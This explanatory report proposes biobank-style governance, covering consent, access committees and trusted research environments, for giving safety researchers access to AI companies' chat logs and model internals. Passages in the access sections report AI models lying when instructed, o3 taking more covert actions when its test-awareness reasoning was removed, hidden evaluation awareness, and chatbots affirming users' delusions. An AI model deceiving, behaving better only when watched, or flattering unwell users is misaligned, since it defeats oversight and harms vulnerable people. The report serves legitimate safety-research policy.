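# Giving safety researchers access to AI companies' user data and model internals: what biobank governance offers

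## What researchers want to see and what biobanks offer as a model

AI companies keep records of how people use their chatbots and agents, and if a company keeps its models closed, only it can examine their internals. Safety researchers at universities, non-profits and government institutes mostly can't see either. To give them access, a company would have to decide who may see what, for what purpose and with whose permission. Medical researchers faced a similar problem with health records, and part of their answer was the biobank, an organisation that stores health data, and often biological samples, from many volunteers and lets approved researchers study them. UK Biobank, for example, has over 22,000 researchers working with its data.

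### Deployment logs and model internals

Deployment logs record a model's conversations, the actions it takes as an agent, and the flags that safety systems raise. According to *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, a chatbot's logs contain the user's messages, the system's responses, and metadata such as timestamps, the system's version, refusals, breaches of the usage policy, and whether the user asked for a new answer. Companies may also hold device and location data, but Nicholas leaves those out of the discussion because they carry a high risk of re-identification, which means working out whom a record describes after names are removed.

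Logs help show how often something happens. A tester can show that a chatbot is capable of giving dangerous medical advice, but not how often it gives such advice to real patients. As an example, Nicholas describes how researchers found that leading chatbots gave out wrong polling places and voter registration rules, and how Google shortly afterwards stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions anywhere in the world. Without figures on how many people had been asking, nobody outside the company could tell whether the block prevented more misinformation than useful answers. Even full logs would not always show what a user intended, because a phishing scammer and someone who is really owed money could send the same request for an email chasing an unpaid debt.

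*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) defines the main kinds of model internals, the values behind a model's output. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Token probabilities are the probabilities the model computes at each step for every possible next token. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output. Weights, also called parameters, are the learnt values that determine how the network processes every input. Researchers call access black-box when they see only outputs, grey-box when they see some internals, and white-box when they see all internals, including weights.

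Bucknall and Trager reviewed published papers and interviewed AI researchers to find out what access different kinds of research require. Most tests of a model's abilities and safety required only sending it many prompts, preferably after training the model further for the task. Interpretability research, which tries to explain why a model behaves as it does, often required both reading and changing the model's internals. The interviewees wanted safety testing to examine more than a model's observed behaviour, but they disagreed about how attainable that was.

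A hypothetical project, called the example study here, shows why researchers might want both conversations and activations. A university team wants to know how a chatbot answers users who show signs of delusion, so it requests 20,000 conversations, and activations for 500 of them. The conversations would show how often the chatbot goes along with a false belief, and whether it does so more as a conversation gets longer. The activations might reveal whether the model carries a signal that the user is unwell even when its reply agrees with the user. If it does, the fault lies in how the model uses that signal, which calls for a different fix than a missing signal would. Activations exist only while a model is running, so someone would have to run the 500 conversations through the same version of the model again and record the activations. If the company has retired that version, this part of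 the study is impossible.

### Company reports and public collections

Without access, the team could start with the reports that companies publish about their own users. Google published one on 23 July 2026. According to Nordqvist (2026), in *What Google's new AI study tells us*, it draws on 15 million anonymised conversations from over 150 countries and is the largest study of its kind. No outside group has data on that scale, but the company chooses the questions. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, object that the reports from OpenAI and from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, apply fixed categories and inferred demographics, and release only summary statistics that outsiders cannot re-analyse. In their own dataset of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, people used the same product for different local needs in each country, which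 a global total hides.

Outside researchers cannot see what a company leaves out of the categories it reports. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that recent reports by two companies did not mention erotic or pornographic content, and adds that companies have little financial motive to be forthright about it. Delusion is at least as awkward a subject. Even if a company published the share of its conversations that show signs of delusion, the example team could not read any of them to see what the company had counted as a sign.

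Public collections have the opposite strengths. For the best known, WildChat, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI set up two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, and recorded the conversations of people who agreed to this in exchange for free use. The extended release runs from April 2023 to July 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) describes it as holding full conversations with rich metadata, so anyone can check a claim against the text. But *AI Fiction in the Wild* points out that people who find a chatbot on Hugging Face are probably more technical and more "online" than the average user. One released version also omits every conversation flagged as toxic, and these are among the conversations a safety researcher would most want to read.

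Most of the conversations are also short. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) compared chat datasets and found that two-turn exchanges make up over 60% of WildChat and 67% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. Most of this material is therefore no use for studying false beliefs that grow over a long conversation. Researchers also can't use it to work out how often the problem occurs. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which used several such collections, treats none of them as a random sample, because users select themselves first into a platform and then into the terms on which it shares their chats.

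Anthropic (2026) saw the practical consequences that spring, when three outside institutions studied its usage data in a pilot. They used Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, a system in which Claude answers the same question about many conversations and researchers see only the resulting categories and percentages. Because the partners could not read the Claude conversations, they tested their questions on WildChat first. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, which Anthropic attributed to WildChat's lean towards casual and creative use. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it owns the alternative, but the *ThoughtTrace* figures give independent reason to doubt that WildChat resembles ordinary use.

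Researchers can also ask users to donate their chats. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), on vulnerable users of companion chatbots, is the closest to the example study. It began with 553 donated transcripts and kept 145 after removing those that were too short to use or were role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. Donation can also work at a much larger scale. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States shared a year of their ChatGPT history, and the analysis covered 3.4 million conversations. On everyday subjects such as health and schoolwork, this dataset is a serious rival to the company reports. But it covers only one product in one country, people with delusions may be less willing than others to join a panel, and donors can't provide a model's activations.

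In 2026 a project called the AI Observatory compared the company reports with independent data. Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* (MIT Technology Review) that researchers from Stanford, MIT and other institutions pooled seven existing datasets, all collected with users' consent. The pooled data cover 24,521 conversations from 2023 to 2025, containing 85,633 turns (a prompt and its response), from 5,000 users and 52 models. The company reports tended to miss differences in use between models, even models from the same company. Shayne Longpre, who led the work with Anka Reuel of Stanford, said that no single company report gives a complete account.

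The Observatory averages fewer than 500 conversations per model, and Google's report draws on about 600 times as many conversations in total. If, hypothetically, one conversation in a thousand showed signs of delusion, the whole Observatory would contain about 25 of them. Researchers can use it to show that the company reports are incomplete, but it is too small to measure rare harms, which are much of what safety research is about.

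### Proposals from 2023 and 2024

Bucknall and Trager had asked for something better several years before, in October 2023. They started from structured access, which lets people interact with a model in a controlled way without being given the model itself. They argued that each study should get the minimum access it needs, and found that researchers were dropping projects because they lacked access. They proposed a "research API", a version of the interface that outside software uses to send requests to a model. It would show token probabilities, allow extra training, keep old versions available and give access to families of related models, at least for sufficiently trusted researchers on relevant projects.

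That proposal concerned models, but in August 2024 Nicholas compared three ways for researchers to get access to the logs. User donations raise few privacy concerns but produce a biased sample. Transparency reports also carry little privacy risk, but companies can shape them to suit their own interests. Direct access avoids both problems but poses the greatest risk to users, and Nicholas was unsure that technical protections could ever reduce that risk enough. A company could lower it by running queries on researchers' behalf, and Nicholas recommended that companies pilot larger programmes.

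In the same month, *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. None shared information about usage trends. The developers also chose who could join their access programmes, which let them favour research that suited their priorities or posed less threat to their business. Harrington and Vermeulen wanted an independent body to mediate access, and thought this would probably require legislation or other government action.

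Some of what was proposed has since happened. Companies publish usage trends, the Rutgers panel is a donation scheme, and Anthropic's pilot is close to what Nicholas meant by running queries for researchers. The proposals offered less on day-to-day matters that biobanks handle routinely: who reads the applications, what the contract forbids, and who inspects the results.

### How a biobank works

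UK Biobank holds biological, health and lifestyle information from 500,000 volunteers, including genetic sequences, medical images and healthcare records. Researchers in more than 60 countries use the data and have published over 18,000 papers. They get access through a sequence of controls broadly similar to those at other large biobanks.

A biobank's process begins with volunteers, who give broad consent, which is permission given once for a wide class of future research. A researcher then applies, and an access committee decides whether this person may use the data, for what purpose and on what terms. The researcher's institution signs a material transfer agreement (MTA), a contract that binds it to the terms of the custodian, the organisation that holds the data and controls access. The custodian removes names and other identifiers. Researchers analyse the data in a trusted research environment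 (TRE), a computing system from which they cannot remove it. Before results leave, someone inspects them for anything that could expose an individual. This step is called output checking, and the checkpoint is often called an airlock. OpenSAFELY's *Releasing research outputs from the Level 4 server*, part of the manual for a British platform for health records, describes a procedure in which researchers first apply statistical disclosure controls to their own results and trained checkers then review them.

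Custodians commonly organise these controls under the Five Safes. *Five Safes*, by Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, presents the framework as a tool for designing and judging systems of data access. The framework's website, *The Five Safes*, frames the five as questions about whether this use of the data is appropriate, lawful and ethical (safe projects), whether the users can be trusted with the data (safe people), whether the data themselves could identify someone (safe data), whether the place where they work on the data limits misuse and mistakes (safe settings), and whether the published results could identify someone (safe outputs).

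A custodian has to judge the answers together, because strength in one can make up for weakness in another. HDR UK's *Five Safe Framework*, written for health-data environments, treats them as controls that can be adjusted by degree. At one extreme, the publisher of an open file can't control who downloads it or where, so the data must be harmless in themselves. The example study is near the other extreme. Nobody can reliably remove every identifying detail from 20,000 intimate conversations and leave them worth reading, so the protection has to come from the choice of people, the environment and the checks on results.

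The biobank model has sometimes failed. Some researchers accidentally put de-identified participant data in online repositories when they shared their code. UK Biobank's *The world’s most comprehensive biomedical dataset* addresses this problem in a March 2026 reply to the Guardian.

The table gives each part of a biobank and its nearest counterpart at an AI company.

| Part of a biobank | Which of the Five Safes it serves | Counterpart at an AI company |
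|---|---|---|
| Custodian | All five | The company, which holds both the logs and the model |
| Broad consent | Projects | A research permission that users give in the product's settings or terms |
| Removal of identifiers | Data | Removal of names and personal details from chats; for internals, release of only the values a study needs |
| Access committee | Projects, people | A panel that judges applications; in its pilot, Anthropic chose the three institutions itself |
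| Material transfer agreement | People | A research contract; Anthropic limited its right to review findings to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy |
| Trusted research environment | Settings | A closed workspace for conversations, or a query system such as Anthropic Insights; a research API for internals |
| Output checking | Outputs | A privacy review of results, and a check for details that would help people get round the model's safeguards |

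Biobanks are an imperfect model in three main ways. Biobank volunteers signed up for research, whereas people use chatbots to get help. Chatbot users also name spouses, colleagues and friends who never gave consent. And AI companies are themselves being studied, so a company reviewing an application for access may be deciding whether to allow research that could embarrass it.

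## Deciding how much access a study needs

Before a company can judge an application, somebody has to work out how much access the study needs. Bucknall and Trager called the minimum "minimally sufficient access". Each extra conversation a study sees exposes another person, and each extra value from inside a model reveals a little more about how the company builds its models. Deeper access also costs more. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want access to be proportional to an audit's scope and to the confidence people need in its findings. They loosely estimate that the lightest of their four grades of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the most thorough several million dollars a year.

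A team can work out the minimum access it needs from the result it hopes to publish. To report a frequency, it needs counts, which were missing in the case of Google's block on election questions. To describe how the model behaves towards users, it needs text, and to explain that behaviour, it probably needs internals. Once the team has identified the least revealing records that could contain the answer, it should check whether a larger number of them could replace more revealing data before calculating how many it needs.

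### The ladder of access

The table runs from the least revealing kind of access to the most.

| Access | What a researcher can find out | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped usage counts | How common a subject or behaviour is, and how that differs over time or between countries | Users very little, unless a group is small; the company, if the figures are embarrassing or useful to rivals |
| Single conversations | What users asked and how the model answered; whether the categories behind the counts make sense | Users, and anyone they mention |
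| Agent logs | What an agent did, in what order, and whether the company's monitoring caught it | Users whose files and accounts the agent handled; the company, whose monitoring methods the logs reveal |
| Token probabilities | How close the model came to giving a different answer | The company, through clues to the model's size and design |
| Activations | Whether the model registers something that its answer leaves out | The company; also users, if the activations come from their conversations |
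| Weights | Almost anything about the model, including how it behaves after someone alters it | The company, which could lose control of its model; the public, if someone removes the safeguards |

The order is only approximate, and a study can use a high rung without the ones below it. For example, researchers who write their own prompts can study activations without seeing any user's data. Agent logs also vary in whom they expose. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, under an agreement with the company quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR will get saved versions of the model, records of what the model did in training and testing, and the monitoring records. Logs like these mainly expose the company, but logs of an agent working through a customer's email would also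 expose the customer.

Token probabilities can replace much repeated testing. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who sees only outputs needs tens of thousands of attempts to measure that rate. A tester with token probabilities can read it directly. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a tester could also use these probabilities to work out details of the model's architecture.

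Sharing activations can put users at risk as well as the company. Activations are long lists of numbers that no one can read directly, but the user's words can be recovered from them. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, different texts produce different activations. They found no exception in billions of comparisons across six models, and wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input text from the activations.

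*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, two different texts never produce the same full set of last-layer activations, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token. Each list depends only on the tokens up to that position, so someone who has the activations and can run the model can recover the text one token at a time. They try candidates for the first token until the numbers match, then move to the next. For a text of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, this takes at most V × T trials, compared with V^T for guessing the whole text at once. A custodian should therefore protect activations from a real conversation as carefully as the conversation itself.

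### Testing whether data can replace access

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how far more data or computing power can make up for an auditor's shallow access. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learns from labelled examples to carry out the audit using whatever the auditor can see. At the shallowest level, the probe was given only the audited model's output. Deeper levels added the raw score or token probabilities behind that output, then the model's hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. They measured data by the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power by the number of parameters in the probe. They ran every combination 64 times to separate real effects from chance.

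Their first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average prediction for one group of people and for another. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data to have gaps of different sizes, and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate and 500 to 200,000 parameters. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because an auditor with enough of the model's outputs can calculate the gap directly from them.

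In the test of detecting falsified answers, a dishonest developer took the auditor's query but reported the model's response to a similar input that produced the opposite answer. The test used 1,500 small classifiers, with 1 to 1,400 queries for each and probes of 500 to 100,000 parameters.

For this task and the next, Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen falsified answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

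With outputs alone, the probe detected falsified answers no better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.50), regardless of how much data or computing power it had. Adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it keeps information about the input that later layers lose. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model. An auditor who suspects a company of doctoring its answers therefore has a strong case for access to internals, because the company would struggle to fake several consistent layers but could easily swap one answer.

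The third task was to detect lies by four language models with openly available weights: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probes had 1,200 to 30,000 parameters and were trained on 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model. In each transcript, a user asked whether a statement was true, and in some, the model had been told to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly.

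Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probe's AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer, the probe reached 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and 0.92 with only 100, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Results varied considerably between models. From the reply text alone, AUROC was 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, and on Mistral more data could make up for the missing layers. An access rule that suits one model may therefore give researchers too much or too little access to another.

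These results came from the kind of lie the probes were trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knew something when a user stated a harmful purpose. On these, average AUROC with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models lied by choosing a different answer under similar pressure, the probes did no better than guessing on Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). When the probes could see hidden layers, training on more transcripts made them slightly worse, on average, at detecting new kinds of lies, probably because they learned the peculiarities of their training examples.

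That fall matters more to an access programme than the difference between 0.92 and 0.90. Safety researchers mostly look for deception that nobody has labelled yet, and a probe might still miss it even if the company shared activations from every layer. A team that asks for activations should explain how it will test its probe on cases unlike the ones used to train it.

The experiment also can't show how much user data a study needs, because it didn't vary access to deployment logs. Its data were queries sent to small classifiers and transcripts from a benchmark, and neither came from real users. Goyal and colleagues say others could add logs to the method. Until someone does, their results can't be used to estimate how many real conversations would be as useful as one layer of activations. Their figures are also minimums for what each level of access makes possible, since a better auditing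 method might achieve more with the same resources.

### Three levels for dangerous-capability tests

Charnock and colleagues propose standard terms for requests to test whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. They distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for testing, and combine these into three levels.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | When it might suit |
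|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including written reasoning, earlier saved versions and versions without safety training | Minimal: for example, the system prompt and a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also token probabilities, further training on the evaluator's data, and responses from the safety filters | Substantial: for example, how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | A large jump in ability |
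| AL3 | White-box: also activations, gradients (which show how changing each weight would affect a result) and full access to the filters | Comprehensive: for example, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues matched the levels to the standards in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. The 20 days also come from the Code. In practice, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is enough time to find obvious problems but seldom enough to design a new test or repeat one that failed. Giving evaluators deeper access without more time could therefore achieve little.

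The levels are useful for describing the access an evaluator received, but they are a poor way to request it. The lie-detection experiment needed activations from one hidden layer. Charnock and colleagues count some activations as grey-box access in their general definitions, but their levels include activations only at AL3. A team that asked for AL3 to get one layer would also be asking for gradients, full access to the safety filters and internal reports, so it would do better to ask for just that layer. The levels also leave out users' conversations, so they cover only part of the ladder.

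### The argument for white-box access

Bucknall and Trager found that most safety tests in 2023 needed only a model's outputs. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and the auditing group AVERI argue in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) that outputs are no longer enough for the most serious risks. The problem is that a model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better than it would in real use. If it does, more tests of the same kind produce more misleading evidence.

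Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to try to measure how suspecting a test affects its behaviour. Removing passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Models can also recognise a test without writing about it. When Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model, it found unstated evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness.

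Apollo concludes that evaluators need, at minimum, the model's raw written reasoning, its activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to train the model further. If a company can suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested, outside evaluators should get an equivalent method. More generally, they should get whatever access the company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that outside evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works equally well.

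The evidence supports some of these demands better than others. The o3 experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary outside access doesn't allow, but it didn't require activations. The Mythos Preview figures support access to activations, because researchers reading only the text would have missed most of the awareness. Apollo says activations are harder to disguise through training than outputs. But Goyal and colleagues' experiment had weak results on new kinds of lie, which suggests that evaluators with access to activations could still miss the deception. Apollo also does this testing as a business and would benefit from the access it recommends.

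Companies object mainly over security and trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) says that Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators will take what they learn inside one company to a rival. Charnock and colleagues write that an evaluator with white-box access might reconstruct parts of the model, and that a version of the model without safeguards could help someone carry out an attack. Companies would also have to spare staff to supervise the work.

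Apollo answers that evaluators can work in protected, isolated environments, and Charnock and colleagues point out that a company can let them read internals without the weights leaving its servers. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can already use ordinary paid access to infer features of a model or train an imitation of it, so refusing evaluators doesn't eliminate the risk. Technical controls can't erase what evaluators remember, though. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion is to have company employees watch them work. That would protect secrets but weaken the test. Brundage and colleagues want environments in which the company can neither observe nor influence what auditors do. Some conflict will remain in any environment, since the facts a company most wants to keep secret can be the same ones an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

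Companies have begun to match access to the task. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants assessors who test its safeguards to have grey-box access. In January, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with four outside organisations, including Goodfire, which will analyse model internals. However, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

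By then, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) was calling for more access, equal to an employee's, partly because many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as its model. That is consistent with minimally sufficient access if the research question is about the company, because an evaluator can't learn from activations whether anyone responds when a monitor raises an alarm. But a team studying how a chatbot talks to its users has no such reason to see the company's internal records.

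### Cutting the example study's request

The example team asked for 20,000 conversations showing how a chatbot answers users with signs of delusion, and for activations from 500 of them. One aim of the project is to find out how often such conversations occur, which requires only a count. The team can define the signs, and the company can run a classifier over millions of conversations and return the total. A random sample of 20,000 would be a poor substitute. If one conversation in a thousand shows signs of delusion, the sample would contain about 20 of them, and the team would also have read about 19,980 conversations it didn't need.

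To see how the chatbot responds, the team does need text, but mostly from conversations that the classifier has flagged. The number depends on the precision it wants. To estimate a share p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, it needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

conversations. The requirement is largest when p is 0.5, and a margin of five percentage points then gives n = 384, or roughly 400. The team also wants to compare short conversations with long ones, so it needs about 400 of each, which makes 800.

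Some flags will be false alarms, and there could be a great many when real cases are this rare. If one conversation in a thousand is a real case, a classifier that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of other conversations would produce about 111 false alarms for each real case it finds. The team should therefore read a first batch of perhaps 200 flagged conversations to see how many are genuine before settling the total. If half are, it needs about 1,600 flagged conversations to get its 800. It should also read about 400 that scored just below the classifier's threshold, to see what the classifier misses. The total would then be 2,000 conversations, a tenth of the original request, and about 800 would be relevant, compared with 20 in the random sample. These conversations are also more sensitive than a random sample would be, so the smaller number doesn't justify weaker protection.

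The activations were meant to show whether the model detects that a user is unwell even when its reply plays along. The company can try a simpler test first, which is to run a conversation through the model again and ask it at the end whether the user seems unwell. If the model answers yes, it can recognise the signs, although this doesn't prove that it did so when it wrote the original reply. The team still needs activations to investigate that.

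Researchers can start with the hidden layer nearest the output, which gave most of the benefit in the lie-detection experiment, and ask for more only if that fails. Goyal and colleagues averaged the layer's activations over the reply and compressed them to 256 numbers, instead of using a separate list of numbers for every token. The proof that activations reveal the input doesn't cover a summary like this, so sharing the summary may expose users less, but the company still shouldn't treat it as anonymous.

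The team can train its probe on invented or donated conversations and keep the real ones for testing, because a probe that has learnt only its training examples would fail on them. A test on 100 genuine cases and 100 false alarms, all from the 2,000 conversations already requested, would measure an AUROC near 0.9 to within about 0.04 and one near 0.67 to within about 0.07. That is precise enough to tell whether the probe works, so the team needs only 200 sets of activations instead of 500. It doesn't need token probabilities or weights, and it needs agent logs only if the chatbot was also taking actions for these users.

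The smaller request could miss delusions that look nothing like the team's definition, because the classifier would score those conversations far below its threshold. If the classifier missed half of all cases, the team would have to read about 2,000 unflagged conversations to find one missed case.

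## Getting users' permission

The example team now wants to read roughly 2,000 conversations, many written by people who may be unwell. None of the users could have agreed to the study when they wrote, because nobody had planned it yet. Biobanks have this problem with almost every project they approve. Most use broad consent and decide for themselves which later projects it covers.

### The argument over broad consent

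Medical researchers traditionally asked for consent to one study at a time. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* (Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues, 2019) explains why this suits biobanks badly. Researchers may reuse the same samples in hundreds of projects a year, for decades. Asking every volunteer each time would take money from research, and leaving out the people who didn't reply could bias the results. Volunteers who get too many requests may also start agreeing without reading them.

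Their main argument is that the risks to biobank volunteers depend more on the biobank's rules and competence than on any one project. In a clinical trial, the risks come from what that trial does to people's bodies, so volunteers need to know about it in particular. Once a biobank has a blood sample, the main risks are that information leaks or that researchers use the sample for something the volunteer objects to. A volunteer who understands the biobank's rules therefore knows most of what they need to judge those risks. Mikkelsen and colleagues add that there must also be strong ethical review and continuing communication with volunteers.

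Critics answer that people can't give informed consent to something nobody can describe to them. *Broadening consent* rejects the usual defences, including high benefit and low risk, and argues that the conditions people attach to broad consent would either rule out all research or leave important problems unsolved. *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* also reports the objection that volunteers' values can change after they sign.

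Barn (2025), in *Consent and its discontents*, criticizes how UK Biobank described commercial research to volunteers. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, Barn argues that people consent to something as it is described to them, so a misleading description produces consent to the wrong thing. UK Biobank's leaflets used companies looking for new treatments to illustrate commercial research. Volunteers could ask for more information, but they would have had to think of insurers or ancestry-testing companies themselves before they could ask about them.

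Volunteers themselves seem less worried, at least about uses close to what they signed up for. *The research relationship* (Thompson, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) reports on 12 focus groups with 94 UK Biobank participants, held after a dispute over tissue samples that hospitals keep with medical records. Participants had agreed to share their records, but in an earlier survey about half hadn't realised that these might include tissue. The regulator thought UK Biobank might need to ask permission again, but the focus groups didn't want it to. Some had forgotten what they had agreed to and didn't mind, and participants generally thought choosing suitable research was the biobank's job.

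This is decent evidence that many volunteers want to delegate. But the people who came were probably among the most engaged, and a member of UK Biobank's staff attended every group. The last group met in August 2023, three months before the newspaper reports about insurers.

### Giving people more choice

Dynamic consent replaces the single consent form with an online account. *Dynamic consent* (Kaye, Whitley and colleagues, 2014) describes how participants log in and choose to agree to a broad range of research, decide case by case, or set different rules for different kinds of study. Software attaches these preferences to each person's data, so anyone who receives the data also receives the rules. When a new study starts, the software finds the people whose settings allow it and asks those who chose to decide case by case. People can change their settings at any time and pull out of one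 kind of research without leaving the biobank.

The usual objection to dynamic consent is that constant requests would wear people out. Kaye and colleagues reply that anyone can choose broad consent and hear nothing more. That stops the requests, but people who choose it are again approving unknown uses. *The European Health Data Space and biobanking in Europe* also warns that dynamic consent depends on digital access, literacy and sustained communication. Digital access is much less of a problem for a chatbot company, whose users are already online.

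Under meta-consent, people first say how they want to be asked for permission to use their data. In *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, Ploug and Holm (2017) tested this with a phone app in Denmark. The app explained four options: never allow research, ask about every project, ask only about broad categories, or always allow it. Users then chose one for each type of data and each type of research, and the app estimated how many requests they would get and how much their choices would limit research.

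Of 1,000 people invited, 221 completed it. Their choices depended heavily on who would be doing the research:

| Type of research | Never allow | Ask every time | Ask about broad categories | Always allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1% | 30% | 24% | 45% |
| International | 3% | 55% | 21% | 21% |
| Private commercial | 4% | 62% | 19% | 15% |

The median user needed less than five minutes, and more than three-quarters found the choices easy to understand. But Ploug and Holm didn't test whether users had understood the choices, and participants were probably more comfortable with technology than most Danes. The low refusal rates are still encouraging, because most people who were wary of commercial research wanted to be asked about it and very few wanted to forbid it.

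A simpler alternative is consent by category, or tiered consent, in which people tick the kinds of research they accept. Mikkelsen and colleagues object that projects rarely fit the categories. For example, a university study partly funded by a company is neither clearly public nor clearly private. *Developing a Data Trust Model (Not Only) for Sleep Research* describes a German-designed system that has this problem, because it separates public from commercial users. The system also lets patients choose between sharing individual data and sharing aggregated data. This choice is much easier to enforce, since a custodian can control whether a researcher sees records or only totals.

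### When research goes beyond what people expected

The Havasupai, a Native American tribe from the Grand Canyon, gave blood to researchers at Arizona State University between 1990 and 1994. More than half of the tribe's adults had type 2 diabetes, and members understood that the research was about the disease. According to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*, the consent form covered "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", but the researchers mentioned only diabetes to the donors.

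Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's migration. *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans* notes that the university's ethics board had approved research on schizophrenia as well as diabetes. Members of the tribe said they would have refused the schizophrenia research because mental illness carried a heavy stigma. Hank Greely explains in *The Ethics of Our Inquiry* that the migration research offended them because it pointed to ancestors from Asia, while the Havasupai knew that their people had been created in the canyon. A member of the tribe found out about the further research by attending a student's oral defence of work that used the data.

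The tribe sued in 2004. *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (Mello and Wolf, 2010) reports that the university agreed in April 2010 to pay $700,000 to 41 members, and it returned the samples. Ethical review had failed to protect the donors, because the board approved a use they had never heard about. Removing names more thoroughly wouldn't have helped either, because the members objected to the questions researchers were asking and to what the answers implied about the whole tribe.

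*Health data donated for medical research shared with insurance firms* (Das, Observer, November 2023) reported that UK Biobank had said in 2002 that insurers would not get its data. Until February 2006, the biobank's website stated that this applied to anonymised data too. Between 2020 and 2023, it nevertheless gave access to several companies that serve insurers. One of them, ReMark International, wanted to develop an algorithm to predict disease and death from hospital records and smartwatch data. Das found no sign that insurers had used the data in decisions about anyone's policy.

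UK Biobank rejected the accusation the same day. Its chief executive, Rory Collins, called the article "extremely misleading" (Digital Health, *UK Biobank denies sharing health data without volunteers’ knowledge*, 2023). The biobank argued that the old promise predated recruitment and that volunteers had received revised information when they joined. They had agreed that approved researchers, including commercial ones, could use de-identified data for health research in the public interest. Collins added that an expert committee with independent ethics advice had made the decisions (BioNews, *UK Biobank responds to claim it shared data with insurance companies*).

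The consent form supports UK Biobank's position on commercial research in general, but the biobank's position on insurers is weaker. The leaflet told volunteers that insurers "will not be given any individual's information, samples or test result". UK Biobank says this referred only to identifiable information, but a volunteer could easily have read it as a ban on giving insurers any volunteer data. Das found that the new documents neither mentioned research by insurers nor corrected the earlier promise. Barn notes that people had specifically raised concerns about insurance research when the biobank consulted on its rules.

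The two sides also disagree about whether such research serves the public. UK Biobank says the public benefits from more accurate measurement of disease risk. Metcalf and Sadowski, in *Asserting the public interest in health data*, reply that insurers profit from avoiding people at high risk, and could use the resulting algorithms to charge people who never joined the biobank more or deny them cover. Removing volunteers' names from the data would not prevent that harm.

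UK Biobank could have avoided much of this by naming the uses it would refuse. It had done so for tobacco, stating on a former page of its website that it was "virtually impossible" that an application from that industry would qualify. The NHS's *Where confidential patient information is used* similarly rules out marketing and insurance purposes unless the patient requests them.

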